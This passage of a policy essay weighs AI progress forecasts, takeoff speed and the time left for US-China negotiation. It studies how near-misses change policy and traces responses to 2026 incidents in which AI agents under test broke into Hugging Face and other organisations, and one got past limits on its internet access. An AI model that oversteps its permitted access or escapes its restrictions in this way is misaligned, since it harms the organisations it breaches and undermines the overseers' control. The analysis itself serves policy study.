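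Estimates of the doubling time vary with the years included. METR's January data give 89 days since 2024 but about 196 days since 2019. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's best guess was four months and Eli Lifland's was four and a half. *METR Time Horizons*, an online analysis, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from roughly threefold before 2024. It forecasts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, already takes up a sizeable part of developers' computing budgets.

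If the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every four months, it would double about twice in the 235 days between the Cuban crisis and the signing of the hotline agreement, and twelve times in Guest's four years. If it doubles every seven months, it would double about once in the first period and about seven times in the second. A model that can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours would, after twelve doublings, manage tasks that take more than thirty working years. After seven, it would manage tasks that take about one working year. Even the older, slower seven-month trend implies a great change during a four-year negotiation.

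Extending the calculation to the nine and a half years between the Cuban crisis and SALT I would give a meaningless result. At four months per doubling, the horizon would pass three million working years. The trend covers only about seven years, and it has depended on growth in spending and computing power that cannot continue at the same rate indefinitely.

The danger an AI system poses depends on what it can reach, what it is trying to do and who is watching, so a longer horizon does not necessarily mean greater danger. An AI with access to a power grid could do damage with a command that takes a person seconds to type, while another might spend a month harmlessly tidying a database. The tasks used to measure the horizon also have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work does not, and a system that fails half the time is unsuitable for many purposes, including harmful ones.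 The horizon is more useful as a sign of how quickly negotiators' knowledge goes out of date. A definition of dangerous AI that they wrote at the start of a four-year negotiation would describe systems many generations old by the end.

Specialists also have trouble keeping up. Another measure of AI progress is the length of task a model can do without first writing out its reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, researchers forecast that this horizon could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach thirty by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the same researchers, reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes, although it does so well on their tasks that they cannot measure it confidently.

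### When the window might close

Forecasters who estimate when the time for negotiation will run out usually use the arrival of automated AI research as the marker. One reason, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, is that if AI systems can build their own successors, people face a greater risk of losing control of them, and the methods for securing and monitoring them matter much more.

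The AI Futures Project forecasts an earlier milestone, the *automated coder*. A company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software work. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for this was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. Both had brought their dates forward by more than a year in three months.

In August the AI Futures Project added a simpler method based on *uplift*, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, a gain of 1 over unaided work. He assumed that this gain doubles every five months and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20, or a gain of 19. Getting from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months, which gives a date of spring 2028. Two other methods, based on time horizons and company revenue, gave similar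 dates. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledge that they may have leaned towards their existing views without noticing. Their colleague Brendan Halstead thought the model was too confident and lowered its estimate of the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70 to 60 per cent.

On 10 November the AI Futures Project published a further update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". An intelligence explosion is a very rapid takeoff driven by AI that improves AI. The August forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, without government intervention. That is the right assumption for measuring the time left for negotiation if nobody acts, but it gives earlier dates than a forecast of what will actually happen would.

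AI companies have also given dates for automating AI research. OpenAI stated in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI benefits when investors believe it will meet this target. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

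In June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records), reported much later dates. Its median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive before 2100. If it did, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, and a company could automate its research long before that. The institute thinks recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

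If July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, was a risk awareness moment, Guest's central estimate would put the signing of an agreement in July 2030.

| Forecast or target | Date | Signature in July 2030 would come |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence explosion (AI Futures Project, November 2026) | 2027 | about three years later |
| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI's target) | March 2028 | 2 years 4 months later |
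| Automated coder (Kokotajlo, April 2026) | mid-2028 | two years later |
| AI able to build its successor (Clark, 60 per cent) | by the end of 2028 | a year and a half later |
| Automated coder (Lifland, April 2026) | mid-2030 | at about the same time |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (superforecasters) | 2047 | about 17 years earlier |
| AGI, if it arrives before 2100 (experts) | 2050 | about 20 years earlier |

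At the fast end of Guest's interval, governments would sign in July 2028, after OpenAI's target but before Lifland's and Clark's dates. At the slow end, they would sign in 2034, before both dates for AGI. A hotline agreement negotiated as quickly as the one after the Cuban missile crisis would be signed by March 2027, before every date in the table except possibly the first. The case for acting early is therefore strongest for limits on development, which take years to negotiate. Simple communication channels might be set up in time even if governments began only after a scare.

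None of these dates marks exactly when the time for negotiation ends. An automated coder might be useless without new ideas to test, or events might move so fast after it arrives that outsiders don't have time to notice any later milestone.

### How fast takeoff could be

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI could bring a century of technological progress in a decade. The world's human research workforce grows by a few per cent a year, while the amount of research that AI could do grows many times over each year as developers add chips and find more efficient methods. Once AI contributes as much to research as people do, total research effort would start to grow at close to AI's rate. If politics had to move ten times faster to keep up, the thirteen days of the Cuban missile crisis would shrink to 31 hours, and the 235 days between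 the crisis and the hotline agreement to less than four weeks.

*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that within a year or two the effective workforce of each leading American laboratory will grow from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI systems working on better AI.

Whether so many AI researchers would produce a takeoff depends on how much each improvement helps with the next. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, set out the condition for progress to keep accelerating even if developers added no more people or chips. Better AI increases research effort, more research yields more efficient algorithms, and more efficient algorithms produce better AI. Acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities exceeds one:

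*return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to better algorithms > 1*

Each quantity is an elasticity, the percentage by which an output grows when an input grows by one per cent. Cunningham and his co-authors put the return to research at about 1, because the efficiency of algorithms and the resources spent on research had both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the last quantity at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score. The middle quantity must then exceed 1 divided by 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that one more point on the index has to raise research effort by about 15 per cent.

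The best available evidence puts the productivity gain per point below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up programmers at all. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and meeting the threshold would have required more than a ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very probably overestimated the effect. Kokotajlo estimates a twofold speed-up, which would be only about 4 per cent a point.

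This is an average over a year or more, and the paper's authors think the effect is getting stronger. Two of them, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham, called the calibration "very loose" in a note for METR (2026) and wrote that they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Kokotajlo could accept every number in the calculation and still expect an explosion in 2028, because his forecast depends on how fast uplift is growing and the calculation only estimates its effect so far.

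An acceleration might also fade. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in 2024 OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power on experiments and other work that did not go directly into a released model. An AI that writes the code for an experiment in a minute may still have to wait weeks for chips to run it on. Some new methods help only at a large scale, so they are of little use without more computing power. Data may run short, and local opposition has already stopped some data centres in the United States.

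AI agents may also do best at whatever is easy to improve. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares them to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. METR tested agents on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Human contributors had made the training 33 times faster through 82 successive improvements, and METR estimated that a further one per cent speedup took them about 16 hours. Six AI models, with budgets of up to $10,000, started from a version people had already optimised heavily. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions.

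Halstead's simulations show how little anyone knows about the length of a takeoff. He thought automating chip production would make a takeoff of more than five years quite unlikely, so he capped its length at two, five or ten years, or left it uncapped, each with equal probability. He also worried about delays his model left out, so he set a minimum of six months in a quarter of the simulations. A five-year takeoff would leave time for Guest's agreement even if talks began at the start of the takeoff, but six months would be less than the two superpowers needed for the hotline.

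### What a close race does to a pause

Developers could allow more time for negotiation by pausing, but a company in a close race can't pause for long without losing its place. By the AI Futures Project's figures, the best score on the Epoch index rises by about 15 points a year, or one point every 24 days. Claude Opus 4.8 is one point ahead of its predecessor, Opus 4.7. A company with a one-point lead would lose it by pausing for 24 days while its rivals kept improving at that rate.

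Countries have a little more time. The AI Futures Project puts Chinese models about seven months behind the best American ones on the same index, slightly less than the 235 days it took to agree on the hotline. If the United States alone paused for that long, China could catch up, and after a four-year pause the United States would be far behind. The index is a rough guide to these leads, because companies may have better unreleased models and a developer that falls behind can copy some of the leader's work.

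A developer that paused during an accelerating takeoff would lose even more ground. Cunningham and his co-authors note that small differences in technical skill between developers could then become large differences in power. A company that believes this will be most afraid to pause when a pause would do the most good.

A close race makes it harder for a developer to gain time by pausing alone, but it gives rivals more reason to agree on a joint pause before they need one. SALT became possible once the two superpowers were roughly equal and neither had a large lead to protect. Developers who are nearly tied would likewise give up little by pausing together, as long as each could check that the others had stopped.

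### Whether AI could speed up the talks

If AI makes everything else faster, it might make diplomacy faster too. Negotiators could use it to translate, compare drafts and search for packages of concessions that both sides might accept. It could also catch technical mistakes like the US Air Force's inflated count of Soviet earthquakes, but only if someone were willing to give it the secret data.

AI may be more useful for checking compliance. A program could read a data centre's records and report only whether a training run had exceeded an agreed limit, without revealing how the model worked. That would ease the old fear that inspectors are spies. Each government would still have to trust software that the other might have written or tampered with, and a government that wanted to cheat could use AI to forge the records.

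Cunningham and his co-authors expect AI to advance fastest at tasks whose results are easy to verify, such as programming and mathematics. Searching data-centre records is somewhat like those tasks, but judging what Xi or Trump would accept, and whether he could persuade his officials to accept it, is not. In 1963 the envoys in Moscow took ten days to finish the text of the test ban, and the Senate approved it seven weeks after the signing. Faster drafting would have saved only some of those ten days.

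## Whether near-misses change policy, and what the AI incidents of 2026 changed

Governments would gain more time by starting to negotiate earlier than by drafting faster. They could start earlier if they learned from near-misses what they would otherwise learn only from a crisis. The Cold War record is discouraging, because the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 led to no agreement. Accidents with reactors, chemicals and viruses provide more cases to compare, as do several incidents that AI developers had in 2026.

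### Problems, proposals and politics

In the late 1970s, the American political scientist John Kingdon studied why a government suddenly acts on a problem it has ignored for years. He interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists in Washington who worked on health and transport, and concluded that new policies depend on three *streams* that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix, often after an accident or an alarming statistic. In the policy stream, specialists develop proposals and argue over them, usually for years and without result. The political stream consists of elections, changes of government, public mood and pressure from organised interests.

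When the three streams come together, a *policy window* opens. It may close within months, so somebody has to be ready to push a proposal through. On this account, an accident changes only the first stream. It doesn't supply a workable proposal or replace a hostile president, which would explain why similar accidents lead to a treaty in one decade and to nothing in another. The hotline of 1963 fits this account well, since the Cuban crisis exposed a problem that both governments had already proposed to solve, and both leaders wanted better relations at the time.

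Kingdon's model is easy to apply after the event because anyone can explain a failure by finding that one stream was missing. It also describes American domestic policy, where one government decides. For an international agreement, the streams have to meet in at least two countries at about the same time.

### Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the ozone hole

On 28 March 1979 a cooling failure, which operators made worse, partly melted a reactor core at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radiation escaped, but about 140,000 people left their homes. American regulators overhauled operator training and emergency planning. By December the nuclear companies had founded an institute to inspect one another's plants. Other governments studied the American reports and revised their own rules but did not negotiate a treaty. Nobody abroad had been harmed, and the United States could correct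 the faults by itself.

The Chernobyl reactor in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government kept silent until workers at a Swedish power station detected the radiation two days later. On 26 September, five months after the explosion, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) adopted two conventions. One requires a country to notify others of a nuclear accident whose effects may cross its borders, and the other covers emergency assistance. The notification convention came into force a month later.

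Governments could move this fast largely because the agency already existed. The Soviet Union was a member, so nobody had to persuade it to attend a conference organized by its rivals, and the staff included both nuclear engineers and lawyers who could draft a treaty. The agency had also published voluntary guidelines on both subjects in 1984 and 1985. Three Mile Island had prompted that work, and the drafters drew on it, so the accident contributed to the treaties of 1986. The conventions were narrow, however, because they required countries to report accidents but not to build safer reactors. Governments did not adopt a convention on reactor safety until 1994.

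The contrast between Three Mile Island, a near-miss, and Chernobyl, a disaster, seems to support the view that treaties require real harm, but even severe harm does not guarantee one. The 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan received the same top rating on the international scale as Chernobyl, and governments responded with a non-binding action plan.

The best example of governments acting on a warning is their regulation of CFCs, gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers fought regulation for a decade. In March 1985 governments signed a framework convention that contained no limits on CFCs. Two months later British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and in September 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol,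 which limited the gases.

By then the United Nations Environment Programme had been running negotiations for years. DuPont, the largest manufacturer, had come to support international limits because it expected to sell substitutes. Even the Reagan administration, which disliked regulation, pressed for a strong treaty. Governments agreed the protocol 28 months after the report of the hole, but 13 years after the original warning. Countries have since phased out about 98 per cent of the chemicals it covers, from 1990 levels.

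COVID-19 did far more visible harm than the ozone hole but led to a weaker agreement. Governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate a pandemic treaty and adopted one in 2025, without the United States or any means of enforcement. They already had the World Health Organization, but they could not agree on where the virus came from, and the rivalry between the United States and China made its origin harder to investigate.

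Across these cases, agreement came fastest under five conditions:

- an established body could bring governments together and draft a text for them
- the cause of the harm was clear
- the harm crossed borders
- the main powers' interests did not block a deal
- somebody had already worked out a remedy

This is a small set of famous cases, and anyone who knows the outcomes can easily find the conditions in them. The conditions also overlap. DuPont's substitutes, for example, were part of the remedy and also changed the politics. The list is more useful for spotting which conditions are missing before an accident than for predicting what will happen after one.

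### How a narrow escape can look like success

People may also fail to take a near-miss as a warning, as psychologists and risk researchers have documented in experiments.

Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University published two experiments on near-misses in 2008. In one, people including NASA staff read about the manager of an unmanned space mission. The manager made the same decisions in every version, but the mission succeeded, failed, or escaped failure by luck. Readers judged the lucky manager about as favourably as the successful one, and more favourably than the one whose mission failed. In the other, participants operated a simulated Mars rover and chose whether to drive through a threatening storm. They knew the odds of damage, but those who learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more willing to drive.

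To see why this is a mistake, suppose a severe storm wrecks a rover 40 per cent of the time. The chance of surviving two storms in a row is then 36 per cent, so two escapes are unremarkable. If the odds are already known, the escapes are no reason to change the estimate for the third storm. The participants seem to have felt safer without having learned anything about the danger.

Dillon and Tinsley later found, with Matthew Cronin, that the effect depends on what people hear about the event. People who hear that a house came through past hurricanes undamaged tend to see it as resilient and insurance as less necessary. If they also hear that a tree crushed a neighbour's car, they tend to see the house as vulnerable and are more inclined to protect themselves.

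These experiments tested individuals making imaginary choices, whereas governments have investigators whose job is to resist such impressions. But investigators can help only if they hear about the near-miss. In the autumn of 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Washington misunderstood an ambiguous clearance and narrowly missed a mountain in Virginia. United warned its own pilots but had no established way to warn other airlines' pilots. About six weeks later, a TWA crew made the same mistake and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The near-miss had provided nearly all the information that the crash did, but only the crash led the industry to share it. The US government then created a confidential reporting system, which NASA has run since 1976.

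AI developers are in a similar position to those airlines, except that they also decide how to describe what happened. After a model escapes its restrictions and does little damage, a company can truthfully say that its staff contained the problem, and also that the model might have reached something more important. Dillon and Tinsley's results suggest that officials who hear only the first account will become more relaxed, and that the second is more likely to make them act.

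### The incidents of July 2026 and the responses

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and on 20 July OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organisations during faulty tests dating back to April. It reported a fourth case in September. These were near-misses, since a system with the same freedom could have done much more harm in less lucky circumstances. They do not seem to have been crises, because no leader is known to have feared imminent disaster.

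The table lists the main responses up to the end of November and how matters stood in early December.

| Date in 2026 | Response | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| 18 August | OpenAI announces a two-week pause in part of its training | Temporary; a larger run that it had held back began on 28 August |
| 31 August | Anthropic reports that it stopped some outside tests and paused riskier training | Temporary, for several weeks |
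| 12 September | Dario Amodei of Anthropic publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier" | Anthropic and OpenAI promise to admit outside evaluators; the rest is an appeal |
| 22 September | World leaders propose controls on AI | The United States and China do not join |
| 25 September | The United States and China agree on a dialogue and an incident channel | Announced; no public sign that the channel works |
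| By 25 September | OpenAI says it will pause other work in which its most capable models use tools | Open-ended, until OpenAI trusts its new safeguards |
| 29 September | President Trump and six companies sign a White House accord | Signed, voluntary and legally unenforceable |
| 10 November | Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent describes the dialogue and the channel | A statement of plans |
| 19 November | Trump and President Xi Jinping meet in Shenzhen | Spoken understandings without a published text |

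The companies acted first. OpenAI's announcement came 36 days after the July attack ended, and its directors did not need anyone else's consent. The companies' response is also the most clearly linked to its cause, because the developers said they were pausing to improve their control of the systems that had misbehaved. The first pause was evidently not enough, and a further incident on 20 September, when an agent in training got past limits on its internet access, prompted the broader pause that month.

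In his essay, Amodei looked beyond his own company's conduct and asked the industry to coordinate the pace of its work and governments to cooperate across borders. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed that frontier development needed pacing. The accord of 29 September covers a small part of this: internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The signatures alone will not determine how long the companies keep these promises.

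The proposal of 22 September came in the week of the UN General Assembly's annual debate. China and the United States, whose companies build nearly all frontier models, were missing from the proposal, as one can infer from a headline that accompanied UNN's *China and the US will open an "AI communication channel"* (2026). Three days later, the two countries made their own arrangement.

### What the two governments have agreed

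The American and Chinese texts of the September agreement are nearly identical, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. Both say that the two countries have established a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of the technology and have agreed to establish a channel for incidents. The White House calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while the Chinese State Council calls it AI. The next exchange would take place by November according to the White House, and in November according to the State Council.

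Neither text explains the channel's purpose in detail. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. The two governments also agreed to speed up separate work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

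More than six weeks later, the channel was still in preparation. On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that the two countries were establishing a direct line so that either could promptly warn the other. The Russian state outlet Sputnik quotes him, in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), as expecting to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release". Such an exchange would be more ambitious than one about incidents, because it concerns what developers do before anything goes wrong. He planned to continue the dialogue in Shenzhen, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

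Trump and Xi did discuss AI there. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi told Trump the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. But the whole meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan, Iran and farm exports. By 2 December, neither government appeared to have announced that the November exchange between officials had taken place. Officials may have met privately, or the governments may count the conversations in Shenzhen as the exchange, but the public has no account of what has happened in the dialogue since September.

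Two other results of the summit are even less definite. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. No written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The same day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. He gave no details about their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), an NPR report.

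The company pauses took effect, and some have ended. The White House accord was signed but is not legally binding. The two governments met for their dialogue in September and may have met again since, but the channel is still only planned.

### Talks about a channel before July

The channel came 74 days after the attack on Hugging Face ended, but the timing alone doesn't show that the attack caused it. The idea of an AI channel is older than the attack, just as the idea of the hotline was older than the crisis that preceded it.

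The two governments first agreed to talk about AI in November 2023, when President Biden met Xi in San Francisco. Their officials held one round of talks, in Geneva in May 2024. A second round did not take place as planned after Trump returned to office, according to Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026). Trump and Xi still named AI as an area for cooperation when they met in South Korea in October 2025.

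In the spring of 2026 the United States and China returned to the idea. Reuters' *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports* (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report of 6 May that they were considering official talks, with Bessent leading for the United States. According to the Fudan scholars' summary of the same report, officials had narrowed the subject to three dangers: advanced models that fail or escape control, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and terrorists or criminals who use freely available models for large attacks. The July incidents, two months later, fit the first of these fairly well.

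A channel was already part of the discussion. Four days later Talcott (2026), in *Trump trip to China to focus on Iran, AI, and trade*, quoted an American official who saw the coming summit in Beijing as a chance to consider whether "a channel of communication" should exist. Laurie Chen of Reuters reported that by 13 May White House officials were describing such a channel as essential. She also reported that China had proposed a formal mechanism for dialogue, and that Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, had suggested a no-blame hotline for incidents that AI might have contributed to. Chatham House's *Trump–Xi summit will be about managing US–China rivalry, not resolving it* (2026) also described officials as seeking a communication channel on AI.

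The Beijing summit ended with an agreement to hold talks between the two governments, which the Chinese foreign ministry confirmed on 19 May, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The summit did not produce a channel, and Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026) noted that nobody had signed anything. By 21 July officials were planning to meet in September, before Xi's visit to Washington on the 24th. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) reported this one day after OpenAI identified its agents as the probable attackers, so diplomats are very unlikely to have arranged the meeting in response.

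The idea, the negotiators and the summit date were therefore in place before anyone could react to the incidents. A demonstration of AI's abilities, rather than an accident, seems to have prompted the idea. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The officials Chen quoted in May named Mythos as the kind of system that made communication with China necessary. If April was when the White House became alarmed, the two governments took more than five months to agree on a channel. That is still quick, though they have agreed only in principle.

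The incidents may still have mattered. In May officials were asking whether to set up a channel, and in September they agreed to do so. Lawrence and Nitzberg (2026) reported on 21 September, in *Trump to decide whether to green light US-China artificial intelligence 'hotline' agreement*, that the president had yet to decide, so he could still have refused. By then the subject was far more prominent. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, called the preceding weeks a turning point. In Știrile ProTV's *Donald Trump și Xi Jinping se întâlnesc*, she mentioned models that had got out of their companies, safety researchers who had resigned and chief executives who said the technology was becoming too powerful. After talks in New York with the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, Bessent spoke of a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

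Trump might have agreed to the channel even without the July attack, because leaders who have arranged a state visit want something to announce and a channel commits them to little. The incidents probably made an existing proposal easier to accept, and may have focused it more on accidents. They had a much stronger effect on the companies.

Some responses to AI scares also made the rivalry worse. By July the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to withdraw two of its strongest models worldwide after a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips, and Beijing objected. Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep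 humans in charge of military AI*. Some people conclude from a software attack that everyone should slow down, while others conclude that their own side needs better software.

### The five conditions in 2026

Chernobyl is the case in which governments moved fastest, so it makes a demanding standard for the AI incidents.

| Condition | Chernobyl, 1986 | AI incidents, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Established body | The IAEA, with both blocs as members | None; trade negotiators lead the talks |
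| Clear cause | Clear once Moscow admitted the accident | Clear in July, because OpenAI identified its own agents |
| Harm across borders | Fallout over much of Europe | No known harm by one country's AI to the other in the July attack |
| Favourable politics | Gorbachev was moving towards openness | Frequent summits, but a contest over chips and models |
| Prepared remedy | Published guidelines on notification and assistance | A channel under discussion since May; no shared draft of limits |

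The lack of an AI equivalent to the IAEA may matter most in the long run. The Fudan University scholars point out that trade teams had the practical advantage of already meeting often, but Chen noted that neither of the ministries proposed to lead the dialogue specialises in AI. The IAEA could assemble reactor engineers whom both blocs trusted. Chinese officials had no comparable body to ask for an independent judgement of what OpenAI's agents had done.

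Attribution went unusually well in July. Hugging Face made the attack public within days, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents were responsible. Governments cannot count on attribution going this well, because a developer with less to gain from candour might have kept quiet, and a criminal who uses an AI model has good reason to hide it. In the same month, a cyberattack hit water utilities in Minnesota, and investigators did not quickly establish whether AI had contributed.

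Harm across borders is the condition least satisfied here. An American developer's agents attacked an American company, so Beijing could regard the affair as an American problem, much as foreign governments had regarded Three Mile Island. A comparable attack on a Chinese bank would create a stronger reason to agree on notification, but also to suspect that the attack was deliberate, a danger the radioactive cloud from Chernobyl did not pose.

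Trump and Xi met in May, September and November and planned to meet again in Miami in December, which gave officials regular deadlines. But over the same months their governments argued over chips, espionage and stolen research. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes the two leaders holding hands and briefly hugging in Shenzhen while the dispute over export controls continued.

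One condition was clearly met, another was met only for the simplest remedy, and the rest were weak or mixed. From this, one would expect a modest agreement on communication and no limits on development, which is what happened. The match gives the list some support, but the conditions are worded so loosely that they could also have explained a somewhat better or worse result.

### Fast learning or quick gestures

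An optimist could cite 2026 as good evidence that near-misses change policy. Within 74 days of an incident that killed nobody, the two leading AI powers had agreed to build a line for reporting future incidents. Kennedy and Khrushchev reached a similar agreement only after they had feared nuclear war. Trump had dismissed the dangers of AI and rejected guardrails as recently as September, but in November he promised joint guardrails with China. He said of the technology, "Problem is, it may be too super." Developers stopped profitable work, and competitors endorsed each other's appeals for restraint.

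AFP judged the September visit to be more pomp than substance, and critics of these meetings have a good deal of evidence. The agreement's most concrete promise was to talk again. The November understandings had no text, and the American and Chinese governments had already issued a statement on human control of nuclear weapons in 2024. The Fudan scholars report that the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish research institute in Washington, had warned before the May summit that AI dialogue would mainly serve to make the leaders' diplomacy look good.

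Trump's change of tone is weak evidence of learning in Nye's sense. In Shenzhen, the day before he announced the guardrails, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" and called the technology almost completely good, according to VOA. He was also under domestic pressure. His party had just lost ground in the midterm elections, and KJZZ connects the announcement with a series of technology outages that had led him to replace the White House cyber director. A channel is consistent with everything he believed before July. At most it would be simple learning, since the goal is still to stay ahead without an accidental conflict.

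The comparison with 1963 also needs care because the 74 days and the 235 days end at different stages. The 235 days ended with a signed hotline agreement that included detailed technical terms, while the 74 days ended with two governments announcing in September 2026 that they intended to establish something. The announcement still went further than the one-sided American proposal of December 1962.

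For the same reason, it is too early to call the channel between Washington and Beijing a failure. On 2 December 2026, 142 days had passed since the Hugging Face attack ended. The United States and the Soviet Union had no hotline agreement 142 days after the Cuban crisis either, in March 1963. Washington and Beijing would match the Cold War timetable if they signed a detailed text by 5 March 2027 and had the line working by 15 May.

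Near-misses evidently can change policy without a catastrophe, but in 2026 they did so mainly where someone could act alone or where a proposal was nearly ready. The companies could already stop their own training, and the governments already had a channel on their agenda. Neither government had a proposal for limiting AI development that the other might accept, and the incidents led only to speeches on that issue.

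## Hotlines and incident notices that can be agreed before a crisis

An AI incident channel is easier to agree on than most measures because each side gives up little. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) notes that such a channel would neither restrain either country's AI development nor change the balance of power between them. Like the 1963 hotline, the channel also needs no inspections.

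However, if American officials notify China that a model has broken out of a company's test environment, they also reveal that the company lost control of it, and perhaps how. Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, mention another American worry, that China might demand concessions for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. They think this is less likely if both governments fear AI accidents about equally, because both would then want the channel. China's 2025 national emergency plan already lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics.

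People who have negotiated with China tend to expect less from an AI dialogue. Before the September summit, the former US diplomat Jay Kimmel asked seven former American officials to rate twelve possible topics for such a dialogue. They gave only two a better than even chance of meaningful progress: nuclear risk, and using new models to fix weaknesses in open-source software. The other six respondents, who had taken part in unofficial talks on AI safety, were more hopeful about nearly every topic. Kimmel found most of the thirteen through his own contacts, so the poll is only a hint that experience of official talks lowers expectations.

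### The workshop's six measures

In 2023, OpenAI and Berkeley held a workshop that produced a list of six confidence-building measures for AI. Shoker and colleagues classify the first two, hotlines and incident sharing, as communication measures.

| Measure | Purpose | Standing in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis hotlines | Let rivals ask who or what caused an event | The United States and China have agreed to set up an incident channel, with no public sign that it works |
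| Incident sharing | Spread knowledge of failures | Private groups run public databases, and a few jurisdictions require some reports |
| Model, transparency and system cards | Describe a model's uses, limits and test results | Leading developers publish them, and California requires similar reports |
| Content provenance and watermarks | Show where a text, image or recording came from | China requires labels on AI-generated content |
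| Joint red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) and table-top exercises | Find dangers and rehearse the response | A US government centre has agreements to test major American developers' models before release, according to Karson and Koh |
| Dataset and evaluation sharing | Give developers common safety tests | Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing practices |

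Measures that a company or a single government could carry out alone have advanced furthest, while those that need agreement between rivals are mostly still plans. The workshop left open three questions that anyone designing an incident channel has to answer: what should count as an incident, why anyone would report one, and how to make reports accurate without exposing trade secrets or users' private data.

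### Getting the company to report

An incident channel depends on several people passing on information in turn. A company notices a problem and must tell its own government under a domestic rule. Officials then judge whether the event is serious enough to mention to the other country. If it is, a named office sends a notice, and its counterpart confirms receipt and asks questions. So far the United States and China have announced only the line between the two offices.

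Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) observe in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* that AI developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most incidents and have the least incentive to report it. Even a candid developer sees only part of what happens. It may discover that someone has copied a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but not learn what the thief does with them. A hospital under attack sees the damage but may not know which model the attacker used. If the attacker runs a freely available model on his own computers, no developer has logs to search.

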